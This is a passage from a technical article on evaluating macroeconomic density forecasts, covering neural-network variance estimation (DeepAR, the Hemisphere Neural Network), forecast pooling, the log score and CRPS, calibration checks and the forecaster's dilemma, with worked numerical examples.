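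Survey participants set both the centre and the width of the density, so the width can respond to news that is in no dataset, such as an impending debt-ceiling standoff. The published average histogram is wider than a typical participant's because it also reflects disagreement among participants about the centre.

The survey's GDP histograms refer to growth in a whole calendar year over the year before, whereas the models forecast at a fixed horizon. Participants have almost none of that year's data in February but most of it by November, so the histograms narrow over the year even if the economy is no more predictable. Researchers must allow for this before comparing the histograms with a model's forecast.

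### Neural networks and variances that are too small

DeepAR, developed by Amazon, is a recurrent network that reads a series in order and keeps a memory of earlier values. At each step it outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The version in the five-target exercise has two layers of 400 memory cells, and Goulet Coulombe and colleagues train it to maximize the likelihood of past outcomes. In principle, it can raise the variance when its inputs resemble those that preceded past surprises. However, Amazon's researchers designed the method for large collections of related series, whereas a macroeconomist has a few hundred quarters of data.

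Flexibility becomes a problem once the network fits its training data too well. For one quarter with error r and variance σ², the training loss is proportional to

log σ² + r²/σ²

The first term of the loss rewards a small variance σ², and the second penalises a variance that is small compared with the squared error r². The loss is lowest when σ² equals r². A large network can pass almost exactly through every training outcome, noise included, so r is close to zero in every quarter and so is the best variance. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) shows that as r approaches zero, the gradient that pushes the variance down grows in proportion to 1/σ², so the variance falls faster as it shrinks.

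The network has not memorised the next quarter's outcome, so its errors return to their normal size, but its predicted standard deviation stays tiny. A forecast loses 0.81 nats a quarter on average if its standard deviation is half the right size, and about 47 if it is a tenth of the right size.

The mean of the density may still be accurate. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that a large network can fit its training data perfectly and also give the best point forecasts on new data. Forcing it to fit less closely could therefore correct the variance but make the mean less accurate.

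Measuring the errors on data that the network did not train on is a simple way to get errors of a realistic size. Two networks in the five-target exercise do this, one with GARCH and the other with stochastic volatility. Both start with an ordinary network that has two layers of 400 neurons and minimises squared errors, then fit the volatility model to its held-out errors. Their densities therefore share a centre and differ only in width, which again reacts to past errors.

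Jordahn and colleagues build the same idea into training. They train a network to predict only the mean, freeze it, and then use held-out data to fit a simple variance formula that takes signals inside the network as inputs. On chemical and other non-economic data, this method did about as well as networks that learn the mean and variance together. They also found that many of those joint networks performed well once their variances were corrected using held-out data.

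A network trained first to predict the mean may discard information that matters only for the variance. Credit spreads, for example, might barely help predict next quarter's growth but help a lot in predicting how uncertain it is. Jordahn and colleagues address this by using the network's earlier layers, where less information has been lost.

### The Hemisphere Neural Network

The Hemisphere Neural Network (HNN) estimates the centre and the width together. Its training loss adds up, over all past quarters,

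(yₜ₊₁ − h_m(Xₜ))² / h_v(Xₜ) + log h_v(Xₜ)

where Xₜ stands for the predictors, h_m is the part of the network that forecasts the mean and h_v the part that forecasts the variance. Up to constants, this is the log score of a normal density. Suppose the network misses by two points. With a variance of 1 the loss is 4, with a variance of 4 it is 2.4, and with a variance of 16 it is 3.0. The network does best if it had signalled the right amount of uncertainty.

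The loss alone would run into the collapse described above, so Goulet Coulombe and colleagues surround it with four safeguards.

The predictors first pass through two layers of 400 neurons shared by both halves of the network, one for the mean and one for the variance. Each half, or hemisphere, then has two more layers of its own, and the variance hemisphere ends in a function that outputs only positive numbers. The reason for sharing layers comes from ARCH, where the variance depends on past errors and the errors depend on the coefficients of the mean. To use last quarter's squared error, a network has to compute last quarter's forecast, subtract it from the outcome and square the difference, which is easier with common layers. The network can also use leading indicators, so its variance can react to past errors or anticipate future ones. The 100 trends among the predictors let the variance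 drift slowly, as it would under stochastic volatility.

HNN fixes the average of its variance, h_v, over the training sample because a flexible network could otherwise fit the past equally well in very different ways. It could explain a year like 2008 with a very low mean forecast and little uncertainty, or keep the mean near its usual level and treat the fall as an unlucky draw from a wide distribution. Applied to the whole sample, these two approaches give very different models. HNN sets the average variance to the mean squared held-out error of an ordinary network, so it reflects how unpredictable the target is, and learns only the deviations from that average. If HNN puts the variance at half the average in 90% of quarters, the remaining 10% must have a mean variance of 5.5 times the overall average.

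**Recalibration.** Fixing the average does not fix the individual variances, which could still be far too small in most quarters and enormous in a few. After training, the researchers therefore regress the log of the squared held-out errors on the log of the variances that HNN predicted:

log ε²ₜ = ζ₀ + ζ₁ log h_v(Xₜ) + ξₜ

The fitted values replace the original variances. The constant ζ₀ corrects the overall level, and ζ₁ corrects how strongly the variance moves. If ζ₁ is 0.5, a fourfold rise in the predicted variance becomes a twofold rise. If ζ₁ is zero, the network's signals had no value and the width becomes constant. The researchers also multiply by the average of exp(ξₜ), because exponentiating the average log squared error gives less than the average squared error. With normal shocks, the variances would otherwise be about 3.6 times too small.

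**Subsampled runs.** Setting quarters aside to measure held-out errors leaves fewer for training, which matters when there are fewer than 200 in total. HNN therefore repeats the training 1,000 times, each time from new random starting values and on a random 80% of the sample. Each quarter is missing from about 200 runs, and the average forecast from those runs gives its held-out error. Quarters are sampled in blocks of eight, because a network trained on the quarters on either side of a missing one could estimate it fairly well. The forecast itself is the average of the runs. The researchers acknowledge that it needs far fewer than 1,000 runs, but the held-out errors require that many.

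The recalibration makes the widths about right for past quarters by construction, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be right in the future. A held-out block from 1985 has training data on both sides, from 1984 and 1987, while a forecast for next year has only earlier data. If the economy changes, the forecast errors will be larger than the held-out ones.

Goulet Coulombe's earlier paper, *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap* (2022), contains a first version of the variance hemisphere and shows what anticipation can look like. He estimated the network on US inflation up to the end of 2019 and did not update it. Its inflation forecast for the third quarter of 2020 was badly wrong, but its predicted standard deviation for that quarter and the next was far above the peaks of the 1970s. By early 2021 the forecast band was narrow again and lay above the Federal Reserve's 2% target,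 just as inflation was starting to rise sharply.

The 2020 spike is weaker evidence than it looks because it came after the first lockdowns, when many predictors were far outside the range of the training data and a network could have produced almost any output. It does show an advantage over GARCH, whose predicted variance would have risen only after large errors in forecasting inflation itself. In early 2009, the band widened in time to include inflation that was far from the central forecast. That case was more ordinary and is probably more relevant to the next recession.

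Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also tried a version for inflation with four more hemispheres, for long-run expectations, short-run expectations, economic slack and commodity prices. The variance depends on all four. The HNN in the separate four-variable comparison with professional forecasters also has these hemispheres, so its results do not apply directly to the general-purpose HNN in the five-target exercise.

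### Pools of densities

Instead of choosing one of these models, a forecaster can combine them. The standard method, the linear pool, takes a weighted average of the densities at every possible outcome:

p(y) = w₁ p₁(y) + w₂ p₂(y) + … + wₙ pₙ(y)

with positive weights that add up to 1. The centre of the pool is the weighted average of the centres. The width includes the width of each member and the disagreement between them. If two models have a standard deviation of 1 and centres of 1% and 3%, an equal pool has a centre of 2% and a standard deviation of 1.4. If each model already had the right width, the pool will usually be too wide.

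The pool also limits the damage that one bad model can do. At any outcome, the pool's density is at least each member's density times that member's weight w, so its log score can trail that member's by at most −log(w). For an equally weighted pool of the confident and cautious forecasters, the limit is 0.69 nats. In a year when GDP falls by 1%, the confident forecaster scores 2.9 nats worse than the cautious one, while the pool scores only 0.6 nats worse. With eight equally weighted models, the pool can trail the best by at most 2.1 nats in any quarter.

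Equal weights ignore the models' track records. The alternative is to choose the weights that would have given the pool the best log score in the past. Suppose growth was exactly 2% in nine of the last ten years and −1% in the other. The best weights are then 85% on the confident forecaster and 15% on the cautious one. The pool's average score is 1.31 (lower is better), against 1.37 for the confident forecaster alone and 1.70 for the cautious one. A model with a clearly worse average still gets some weight because it does well when the other does badly.

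Without the recession year, the same calculation would have put all the weight on the confident forecaster. Weighting by past scores can therefore remove the cautious forecasters from a pool at the end of a long expansion, just before they become useful. Equal weights, or a minimum weight for each forecaster, prevent this, but the pool then scores slightly worse in calm years.

Predictive synthesis is a more ambitious Bayesian method. It treats the models' densities as evidence about the outcome, to be weighed as one would weigh the opinions of several experts. In its common dynamic form, the forecaster takes a draw from each model's density and puts it into a regression for the outcome:

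yₜ = θ₀ₜ + θ₁ₜ x₁ₜ + … + θₙₜ xₙₜ + error

where x₁ₜ is a draw from the first model's density, and so on. The coefficients can change over time and need not be positive or add up to 1. The constant can correct a bias that all the models share, which no linear pool can do, and the method can learn that two models make the same mistakes and should not count twice. *Multivariate Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2017) extends it to several variables at once. But the coefficients have to come from the models' past forecasts, of which there are often only a few dozen, and with eight models that leaves very little data for each one.

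## Scoring a density with the log score

Once the outcome y is known, the researcher scores a density f by taking its height at y:

log score = −log f(y)

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. In some fields, researchers use base-2 logarithms, call the result the ignorance score and measure it in bits. One nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is 1.44 bits.

The difference between two models' log scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their densities at the outcome. If a model scores 0.1 nats higher than the benchmark in some quarter, its density at the outcome was about 10.5% higher.

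*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that an influential 2007 article by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery treated higher scores as better, while most later work treats lower scores as better.

### The normal case

For a normal density with centre μ and standard deviation σ, the score is

½ log 2π + log σ + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

The first term is always 0.92. The second rises with the density's width, whatever the outcome. The third depends on the squared distance of the outcome from the centre, measured in standard deviations.

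The table gives the scores of three densities centred at 2%. Two are normal, and the third is a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

| Density | Growth 1.5% | Growth 0.5% | Growth −3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 1 | 1.04 | 2.04 | 13.42 |
| Normal, σ = 2 | 1.64 | 1.89 | 4.74 |
| Student t, σ = 1 | 0.95 | 2.39 | 7.41 |

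The narrow normal density's log score is 0.60 better than the wide one's when growth is 1.5%, but 8.68 worse when growth is −3%. One quarter of −3% growth therefore cancels the gain from about 14 quarters of 1.5% growth.

The narrow density scores better whenever growth is within 1.36 points of the centre. If the true standard deviation is 2, this happens in half of all quarters, even though the narrow density scores 0.81 nats a quarter worse on average. A researcher who looks at only a few ordinary quarters can easily prefer the wrong model.

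Whether the penalty of 13.42 is excessive depends on how literally one takes the forecast's tail probabilities. Growth of −3% or less has a probability of about one in 3.5 million under the narrow normal density and about one in 160 under the wide one. A forecaster who believed the first figure was badly wrong, and the score should reflect that. But most forecasters choose the normal curve for convenience and have no firm view about events five standard deviations out. The Student t density has the same standard deviation as the narrow normal one but scores six nats better at −3%, so the choice of curve can matter as much as the estimate of the width.

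Very large gaps are hard to interpret for the same reason. Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025), in *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, compared two versions of a vector autoregression with skewed shocks, one in which changes in volatility and skewness could affect output, inflation and credit spreads, and one in which they could not. For US output, the first version's total log score was higher by 9.8 nats during the Great Inflation and by 1,108.2 during the Covid-19 period, the latter an average of 221.6 a quarter. A gap of 221.6 nats means that the first version's density at the outcome was about 10⁹⁶ times the second's. A normal density falls by that factor 21 standard deviations from its centre. The gap shows that the second version had in effect ruled out what happened, but its exact size means little and may depend as much on how the densities were computed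 as on the models.

### Properness

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score, under the distribution they believe, by reporting that distribution. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

Many rules that look reasonable fail this test. One example is scoring by the height of the density at the outcome, without the logarithm, which rewards forecasters for reporting more certainty than they have. A forecaster who believes that growth is normal with a standard deviation of 2 would expect a reward of 0.14 for reporting that belief. Reporting a standard deviation of 0.5 with the same centre would raise the expected reward to 0.19, and an even narrower density would raise it further.

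The logarithm removes this incentive, and the proof is short. Suppose the forecaster believes the density g but reports f. The expected score is −∫ g log f, and an honest report would have had an expected score of −∫ g log g. The shortfall is the difference between them:

∫ g log f⁻¹ − ∫ g log g⁻¹ = ∫ g log(g/f)

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f from g. It is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Putting f/g in place of x gives

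∫ g log(f/g) ≤ ∫ g (f/g − 1) = ∫ f − ∫ g = 1 − 1 = 0

Flipping the sign shows that the divergence is at least zero. It is zero only if f and g are the same density, so the log score is strictly proper.

For two normal densities whose centres are d apart, the divergence is

log(σ_f/σ_g) + (σ_g² + d²) / 2σ_f² − ½

The earlier figures for the loss from a wrong width come from this formula, which also gives the loss from a wrong centre. If the width is right but the centre is off by half a standard deviation, the loss is 0.125 nats a quarter, or 6.5 over 52 quarters.

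Better point forecasts also improve the log score if the density's width matches the size of the forecast errors. The average scores of two correctly calibrated normal forecasts differ by the logarithm of the ratio of their standard deviations, so a model whose errors are 10% smaller gains about 0.105 nats.

The guarantee holds only if the researcher scores every quarter, or at least picks the quarters without looking at the outcomes. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and some noise, and compared three forecasters. The perfect forecaster sees the signal. The unconditional forecaster does not, but knows the long-run distribution of outcomes. The extremist sees the signal and always adds 2.5 to it, which is two and a half times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Their mean squared errors imply these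 average log scores:

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| Unconditional | 1.41 | 3.07 |
| Extremist | 5.94 | 1.92 |

The extremist, a forecaster who always predicts calamity, scores far worse than the others over all outcomes but best on the highest 5%, because its forecasts do well when calamity occurs. Scoring models only on recessions would favor the same kind of forecaster. Someone who cares most about recessions can instead use a proper weighted scoring rule, as Lerch and colleagues recommend.

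### Dependence on a single point

Two forecasters each give a 10% chance that growth will be between −2 and −1%. The first puts the other 90% between −1 and 0%, and the second puts it between 6 and 7%. If growth turns out to be −1.5%, both score −log 0.1 = 2.30, although the first put the other 90% much closer to the outcome.

The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the forecast density at the outcome. With more than two possible outcomes, it is essentially the only proper local rule, a result that *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) credits to the statistician José Bernardo. Looser definitions of locality allow other rules that also use the slope of the density at the outcome. Some of these can be computed even if the researcher knows the density only up to a constant factor.

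The argument for locality is that a forecast should be judged only by the probability it gave to what happened. How it divided the rest among other outcomes seems irrelevant, just as a likelihood depends only on the observed data. But if growth turns out to be −1.5%, a central bank that prepared for −0.5% is in a much better position than one that prepared for 6.5%, and it may want a score that reflects the difference. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, regard the choice as ultimately subjective.

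The objection matters less over many quarters. The second forecaster's misplaced 90% will worsen their score in every quarter when growth is near zero, and because the log score is proper, the better distribution will do better on average. The 13 to 17 quarters since the pandemic may be too few for this to happen. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives credit for near misses, and *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) prefers it to the log score for this reason and because it is less sensitive to outliers.

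### Summed scores and the marginal likelihood

For a Bayesian model, the log score has a second meaning. The probability density of a whole series can be written as a product of one-step forecasts:

p(y₁, …, y_T) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The left side is the marginal likelihood, the density the model gave to all the data after averaging over its prior. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum of one-step log scores. A model's total score is therefore minus its log marginal likelihood, and the difference between two models' totals is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which measures the strength of the evidence for one model over the other. A gain of 0.1 nats a quarter over 52 quarters adds up to 5.2, a Bayes factor of about 180. If the two models were equally likely at the start and one of them is true, the better one now has a probability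 above 99%. In macroeconomics neither model is true, so the 99% is best read as a ranking of the two.

Starting the sum in 2007 instead of 1960 gives the log density of the later data given the earlier data, which is the log marginal likelihood up to 2019 minus the log marginal likelihood up to 2006. Gustafsson and Villani's method for handling outliers relies on this subtraction. The later start also makes the prior less important. With a vague prior, a model's first few forecasts are extremely wide and score badly, and a marginal likelihood computed from 1960 includes them. By 2007 the model has seen almost fifty years of data, which removes much of this disadvantage.

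The identity holds only for forecasts one quarter ahead. Forecasts four quarters ahead overlap, so their summed scores are not the log of a joint density. For a vector autoregression, the identity also requires the joint density of all the variables. The summed scores for GDP alone measure how well the model forecasts GDP, which may be what the researcher wants. A model with the best marginal likelihood for 20 variables can still forecast GDP poorly. The identity also requires a single dataset. With real-time vintages, the history changes from one quarter to the next, so the predictive densities no longer multiply into one joint density.

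### Units and signs

The height of a density is a probability per unit of the outcome, so it depends on the unit. If growth is measured in percent instead of decimals, 0.02 becomes 2 and the curve spreads over a range 100 times as wide. Its height falls by a factor of 100 to keep the area under it at 1, so every score rises by log 100 = 4.61. Similarly, multiplying quarterly growth by four to annualise it adds log 4 = 1.39. The change is the same for every model in every quarter, so it leaves the differences between models' scores unchanged but alters percentage gains.

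Goulet Coulombe's results from the five-target exercise show how units affect a table of log scores. One quarter ahead, over 2007–2022, HNN had an average score of −3.87 for GDP growth and −0.24 for the change in unemployment. The lower score for GDP doesn't mean that the network forecast GDP better. A correctly calibrated normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an average score of 1.42 + log σ. A score of −3.87 therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.005, or half a percentage point if growth is in decimals. A score of −0.24 corresponds to 0.19, a sensible figure for unemployment in percentage points. If unemployment were also in decimals, its score would be −4.85 and it would look like the easier target.

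A positive score is not a bad sign in itself either. For GDP four quarters ahead in the same window, DeepAR scored 1.27 and HNN scored −3.61. In percent, the scores would have been 5.88 and 1.00, both positive. The gap between the models, which is what matters, is 4.88 in either unit and very large.

The formula 1.42 + log σ also implies that a perfect forecast does not score zero. Its average score depends on how unpredictable the target is, and no model can improve on that score without better information. Nobody knows this minimum for GDP growth, so a score alone can't show how much a forecast could still improve.

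### Computing the score from simulation draws

A GARCH autoregression, DeepAR or HNN produces one mean and one standard deviation each quarter, which the researcher can put into the normal density formula. A Bayesian model estimated by MCMC instead produces thousands of draws, from which the researcher has to estimate the density at the outcome. Krüger and colleagues compare the main ways of doing this.

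**Averaging the conditional densities.** The researcher computes the height at the outcome of each draw's normal curve, with centre μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ for draw i, averages the heights over the m draws and takes minus the log:

score = −log [ (1/m) Σ φ(y; μᵢ, σᵢ) ]

Here φ is the height of the normal curve. The densities have to be averaged across draws before taking the logarithm. With two draws centred at 2, one with σ = 1 and one with σ = 2, an outcome of −3 has a score of 5.43. Averaging the two log scores instead would give 9.08, which is not the score of any actual forecast.

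Averaging the model's conditional densities over MCMC draws uses the model's formula for the tails, so it needs few draws. Krüger and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of MCMC output from a model whose true forecast density they knew. Averaging only 50 conditional densities came closer to the true density than smoothing 20,000 simulated outcomes, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which corresponds to the log score.

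The method can still be inaccurate far from the centre. Suppose 1% of the draws have σ = 2 and the rest have σ = 1. At −3, the curves with σ = 2 account for over 98% of the height, and the correct score is 9.33. With 100 independent draws, there is a 37% chance that none has σ = 2, and the score is then 13.42. With 10,000 draws, about 100 have σ = 2 and the score is usually within 0.2 of the correct one. MCMC draws are correlated, so it takes more of them to reach the same accuracy.

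**Kernel smoothing** estimates the density from simulated outcomes, one for each parameter draw. It places a small bell curve, or kernel, on each outcome and averages the curves. A common rule sets the width of each kernel to 1.06 times the standard deviation of the outcomes, divided by the fifth root of their number. With 10,000 outcomes and a standard deviation of 1, the width is 0.17.

The kernel estimate works well in the centre, where simulated outcomes are plentiful, but there may be none in the tails. If the true density is normal with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of 10,000 simulated outcomes is typically around −1.8. An actual outcome of −3 then lies about seven kernel widths beyond the nearest simulated one, and the computed score is about 34 instead of the true 13.42. The score also depends heavily on that one lowest draw, and in about a fifth of runs it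 would be below 18 or above 48. Krüger and colleagues found that log scores computed this way varied a lot from run to run even with many draws, and they advise against combining this method with the log score.

**Normal approximation.** The researcher can also fit a single normal curve to the mean and standard deviation of the simulated outcomes. This is stable and quick, but it discards the heavy tails that come from averaging curves of different widths. If half the draws have σ = 1 and half have σ = 2, the approximating curve has a standard deviation of 1.58. An outcome of −3 then scores 6.38 instead of the correct 5.43, and an outcome of −6 scores 14.18 instead of 10.31. The normal curve also has no skew, so it omits the feature that a model with skewed shocks was built to capture. Krüger and colleagues point out that the resulting ranking depends only on each forecast's mean and variance.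 The rule is still proper but no longer strictly proper, because a forecaster can change the shape of the density without changing the score, as long as the mean and variance stay the same. They nevertheless cite evidence that the approximation does little harm in practice.

They also tested all three on US GDP growth, using an autoregression whose variance switches between two levels. They made 74 real-time forecasts from 1996 to 2014 and repeated the estimation 16 times with different random numbers. Averaging the conditional densities gave the most stable and generally the best scores. This test covers only one model and one country, but the result agrees with the simulations and the mathematics.

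The density of an iterated forecast several quarters ahead usually has no simple formula, so researchers use smoothing to estimate it. With normal shocks, they can often avoid smoothing by simulating each path through the second-to-last quarter, after which the forecast for the last quarter is normal, and averaging the resulting normal densities. The same method works for growth over the whole year, because each simulated path fixes the first three quarters and leaves only the last uncertain.

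### Outcomes with zero probability

Survey histograms have the opposite problem from simulated densities, because a participant can assign a range zero probability. If the outcome falls in that range, the log score is infinite, and so is any average that includes it. This happens in the European Central Bank's survey, but *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020), which combines that survey's inflation histograms, reports that such cases are rare. Some occur in the outermost ranges, and others occur because a participant's histogram was so narrow that it left out a range closer to the middle.

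That paper gives the range 1% after the fact, taking the 1% in equal shares from the ranges that had some probability. The participant's score is then −log 0.01 = 4.61. This keeps the score finite, but the score is no longer proper. A participant who honestly gave the range 0.5% scores 5.30, which is worse than the 4.61 of someone who gave it zero.

Setting a floor before the outcome is known avoids this, since everyone then faces the same one. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) uses a floor of one in 10,000 for each expert and one in 100 million for combined forecasts, so the worst possible scores are 9.2 and 18.4. These limits are arbitrary, and with only a few dozen quarters, the choice between a worst score of 4.6 and one of 18.4 can decide who comes last.

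Fitting a smooth curve to the histogram also removes the zeros, but the penalty then depends on the tails of the chosen curve. Another option is to switch to a rule that stays finite. The ranked probability score does, because it adds up squared errors in the cumulative probabilities. *Scoring rules and survey density forecasts* (Boero, Smith and Wallis, 2011) compares it with other rules on histograms of UK inflation from the Bank of England's survey of outside forecasters.

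A histogram's score also depends on the width of its ranges, because a wide range collects more probability than a narrow one. To compare a survey with a model, the researcher should integrate the model's density over the survey's ranges and score both sets of probabilities. This works for the open-ended ranges at either end too, which have a probability but no defined height.

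## Checking the log score against other measures

A model's average log score can depend heavily on one or two quarters, and it uses only the density's height at the outcome. Researchers therefore usually report other measures with it. Some of these can be used to rank forecasts, while others only help identify what is wrong with a density.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The usual second score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It starts from F(z), the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower, and compares it with what happened:

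CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y was at or below the threshold z, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gave a 15% chance of growth at or below zero. If GDP grows, the squared error at that threshold is 0.15² ≈ 0.02, and if it does not, the squared error is 0.85² ≈ 0.72. The integral adds up these errors over all thresholds.

The CRPS is strictly proper, a lower value is better, and it has the same unit as the target. If a forecaster puts all the probability on a single value, the CRPS is the absolute error. For a normal density the integral has a formula, in which Φ and φ are the standard normal's cumulative probability and height:

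CRPS = σ [ w (2Φ(w) − 1) + 2φ(w) − 1/√π ], where w = (y − μ)/σ

The table applies it to the two normal densities centred at 2% from the log score example:

| Growth | CRPS, σ = 1 | CRPS, σ = 2 | Log score, σ = 1 | Log score, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 1.64 |
| 0.5% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 2.04 | 1.89 |
| −3% | 4.44 | 3.88 | 13.42 | 4.74 |

One quarter of −3% growth cancels the narrow density's gain from about 14 quarters of 1.5% growth under the log score, but from only three under the CRPS. When the outcome is far from the centre of a density, the CRPS is roughly the distance between them minus 0.56σ, so the narrow density's CRPS can never be worse than the wide one's by more than 0.56 points. If GDP fell by 30%, the gap in log scores would be 383 nats, but the gap in CRPS would still be 0.56 points.

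### Which of the two to trust

The CRPS is less sensitive to outliers than the log score, and this can matter a great deal. Ferreira and colleagues compared their model of changing volatility and skewness with a version without skewness, using versions of both scores that emphasise the tails. For US output between 1975 and 2023, the skewed model's total log score was 4,577 nats worse, but 4,530 of those nats came from the pandemic quarters. Its CRPS was only 5% worse. Outside the pandemic, the two models' log scores differed by about 0.25 nats per quarter.

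Because the CRPS gives credit for near misses, it also distinguishes between the two forecasters who had identical log scores because each gave the right range a 10% chance. If each spreads the probability evenly within the ranges, the CRPS is 0.70 for the forecaster who put the remaining 90% just above the right range and 6.37 for the one who put it in the 6 to 7% range.

The CRPS is also easier to compute. A researcher can take the average distance between simulated outcomes and the actual one, then subtract half the average distance between pairs of simulated outcomes. This does not require estimating the density's height, so it avoids the trouble with kernel smoothing in the tails.

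The main argument for the log score over the CRPS is that the CRPS's resistance to outliers also makes it insensitive to the tails. A central bank that relied on the narrow density, which all but rules out growth of −3%, made a much worse mistake than a difference of 0.56 points suggests. The log score also ranks models the same whether the target is the number of housing starts or its logarithm, while the CRPS ranking can change.

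Lerch and colleagues add an argument from the theory of statistical tests. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test most likely to detect this for a given rate of false alarms uses the ratio of the two densities, multiplied over all the outcomes. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference in total log scores, so a test based on log scores comes close to the best possible one, as it did in their simulations.

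The argument is weaker when neither forecast is right, which is always the case in macroeconomics. In another of their simulations, the outcomes had a heavy upper tail, and the researchers compared a thin-tailed normal forecast with a mixture that was half right. Tests based on the CRPS favored the mixture more often than tests based on the log score did. Neither score is better in general, and reporting both takes little extra work.

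### Scoring one percentile at a time

The CRPS equals twice the pinball loss, which quantile regression minimises, averaged over all quantile levels. Researchers can therefore split the CRPS by quantile to see which parts of the distribution a model forecasts well.

Chi and colleagues did this for one-month-ahead forecasts of the change in US unemployment since 2000. Their benchmark used only past percentiles of the series. A moderately complex version of their neural network reduced the loss at the 95th percentile by 29%, a little over two standard errors. It reduced the loss by about 6% at the median and the 5th percentile, and was slightly worse than the benchmark at the 10th and 25th percentiles. The predictors were therefore most useful for warning of sharp rises in unemployment, which a single average over the whole distribution would have hidden.

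### Coverage and the probability integral transform

A researcher can also check calibration, which is whether the forecast probabilities match how often things happen. The simplest check is to count how often the outcome falls inside an interval. A 90% interval should contain about 47 of 52 outcomes, but any count from 43 to 51 is consistent with chance variation. An interval that covers only 85% of outcomes would still produce a count in that range about three times in four.

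The probability integral transform (PIT) checks the whole density at once. It is F(y), the probability that the forecaster gave to an outcome at or below the actual one. Under the narrow density above, growth of 1.5% has a PIT of 0.31 and growth of −3% has one of 0.0000003. If the densities are right, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a histogram of them is flat. The table gives the share of PIT values that would fall in three parts of the histogram if outcomes were normal:

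| Forecast density | 0 to 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Half the right width | 26% | 10% | 26% |
| Twice the right width | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Centre one standard deviation too high | 39% | 12% | 1% |

A density that is too narrow produces a U-shaped histogram, because too many outcomes land in its tails. One that is too wide produces a hump in the middle, and one centred too high piles up values on the left. With 50 quarters and ten bars, each bar should hold about five values, give or take two, so only a large fault is visible. Faults are even harder to see in forecasts four quarters ahead, because their errors overlap.

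A forecast can have a flat histogram without being useful. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect and unconditional forecasters both have flat histograms and correct coverage. But only the perfect forecaster uses the signal, which explains a third of the variance of the outcomes. Its densities are therefore sharper, meaning more concentrated, and its CRPS is 0.46, compared with 0.57 for the unconditional forecaster.

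### Miscalibration and discrimination

Scores reflect both calibration and the information in the forecast, and it is possible to separate the two:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The calculation has three steps:

1. Recalibrate the forecasts, for example by regressing the outcomes on them, and score the corrected versions. The improvement is the miscalibration.
2. Score the best constant forecast, which uses no information about individual quarters. Its score is the uncertainty, and it is the same for every model.
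3. Subtract the recalibrated forecasts' score from the constant forecast's. The difference is the discrimination, which measures how well the forecasts tell high outcomes from low ones.

Subtracting the extremist's constant bias of 2.5 gives the perfect forecast, so the CRPS values in the same simulation split as follows:

| Forecaster | CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
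| Perfect | 0.46 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 1.59 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

The extremist has the worst score by far but is easy to repair, while no correction can improve the unconditional forecast.

Until recently, researchers could calculate these components but had no formal test of whether two forecasters' components differed by more than chance. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) provides such a test for forecasts of a mean or a percentile. The method recalibrates forecasts with a straight line because more flexible curves tend to overfit, which biases the components. The usual normal approximation fails when a component's true value is zero, so the paper adds a separate check for that case, which makes the tests conservative.

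They applied the tests to one-year-ahead US inflation forecasts from 1982 to 2020, one set from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the other from the University of Michigan's survey of consumers. The difference in mean squared error was not significant (p = 0.284). Calibration was also similar, but the professionals' forecasts had significantly better discrimination (p = 0.037). The researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the consumers' forecasts had no discrimination.

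An overall score includes the noise from both components, so a test on one component can detect a difference that the overall test misses. But running three tests makes a false positive more likely. A strict correction would raise the p-value for inflation from 0.037 to about 0.11, so that result is only suggestive.

Calibration alone can also favour the wrong model. Dimitriadis and Puke evaluated daily forecasts of the 1st percentile of returns on S&P 500 futures, a type of forecast that banks use to measure risk. Returns should fall below such a forecast on 1% of days. They did so on 1.3% of days for a crude method based on the past 250 trading days, and on 2.3% for a model that uses price movements within the day. The crude method was better calibrated, but it reacted so slowly that its average pinball loss was higher, at 5.1 against 4.0.

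### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes rewards a forecaster who always predicts disaster, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the "forecaster's dilemma."

The reason is a general result about proper scores. Suppose the true density is g, and the researcher multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. The best report is then no longer g but

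f(y) = w(y) g(y) / ∫ w(z) g(z) dz

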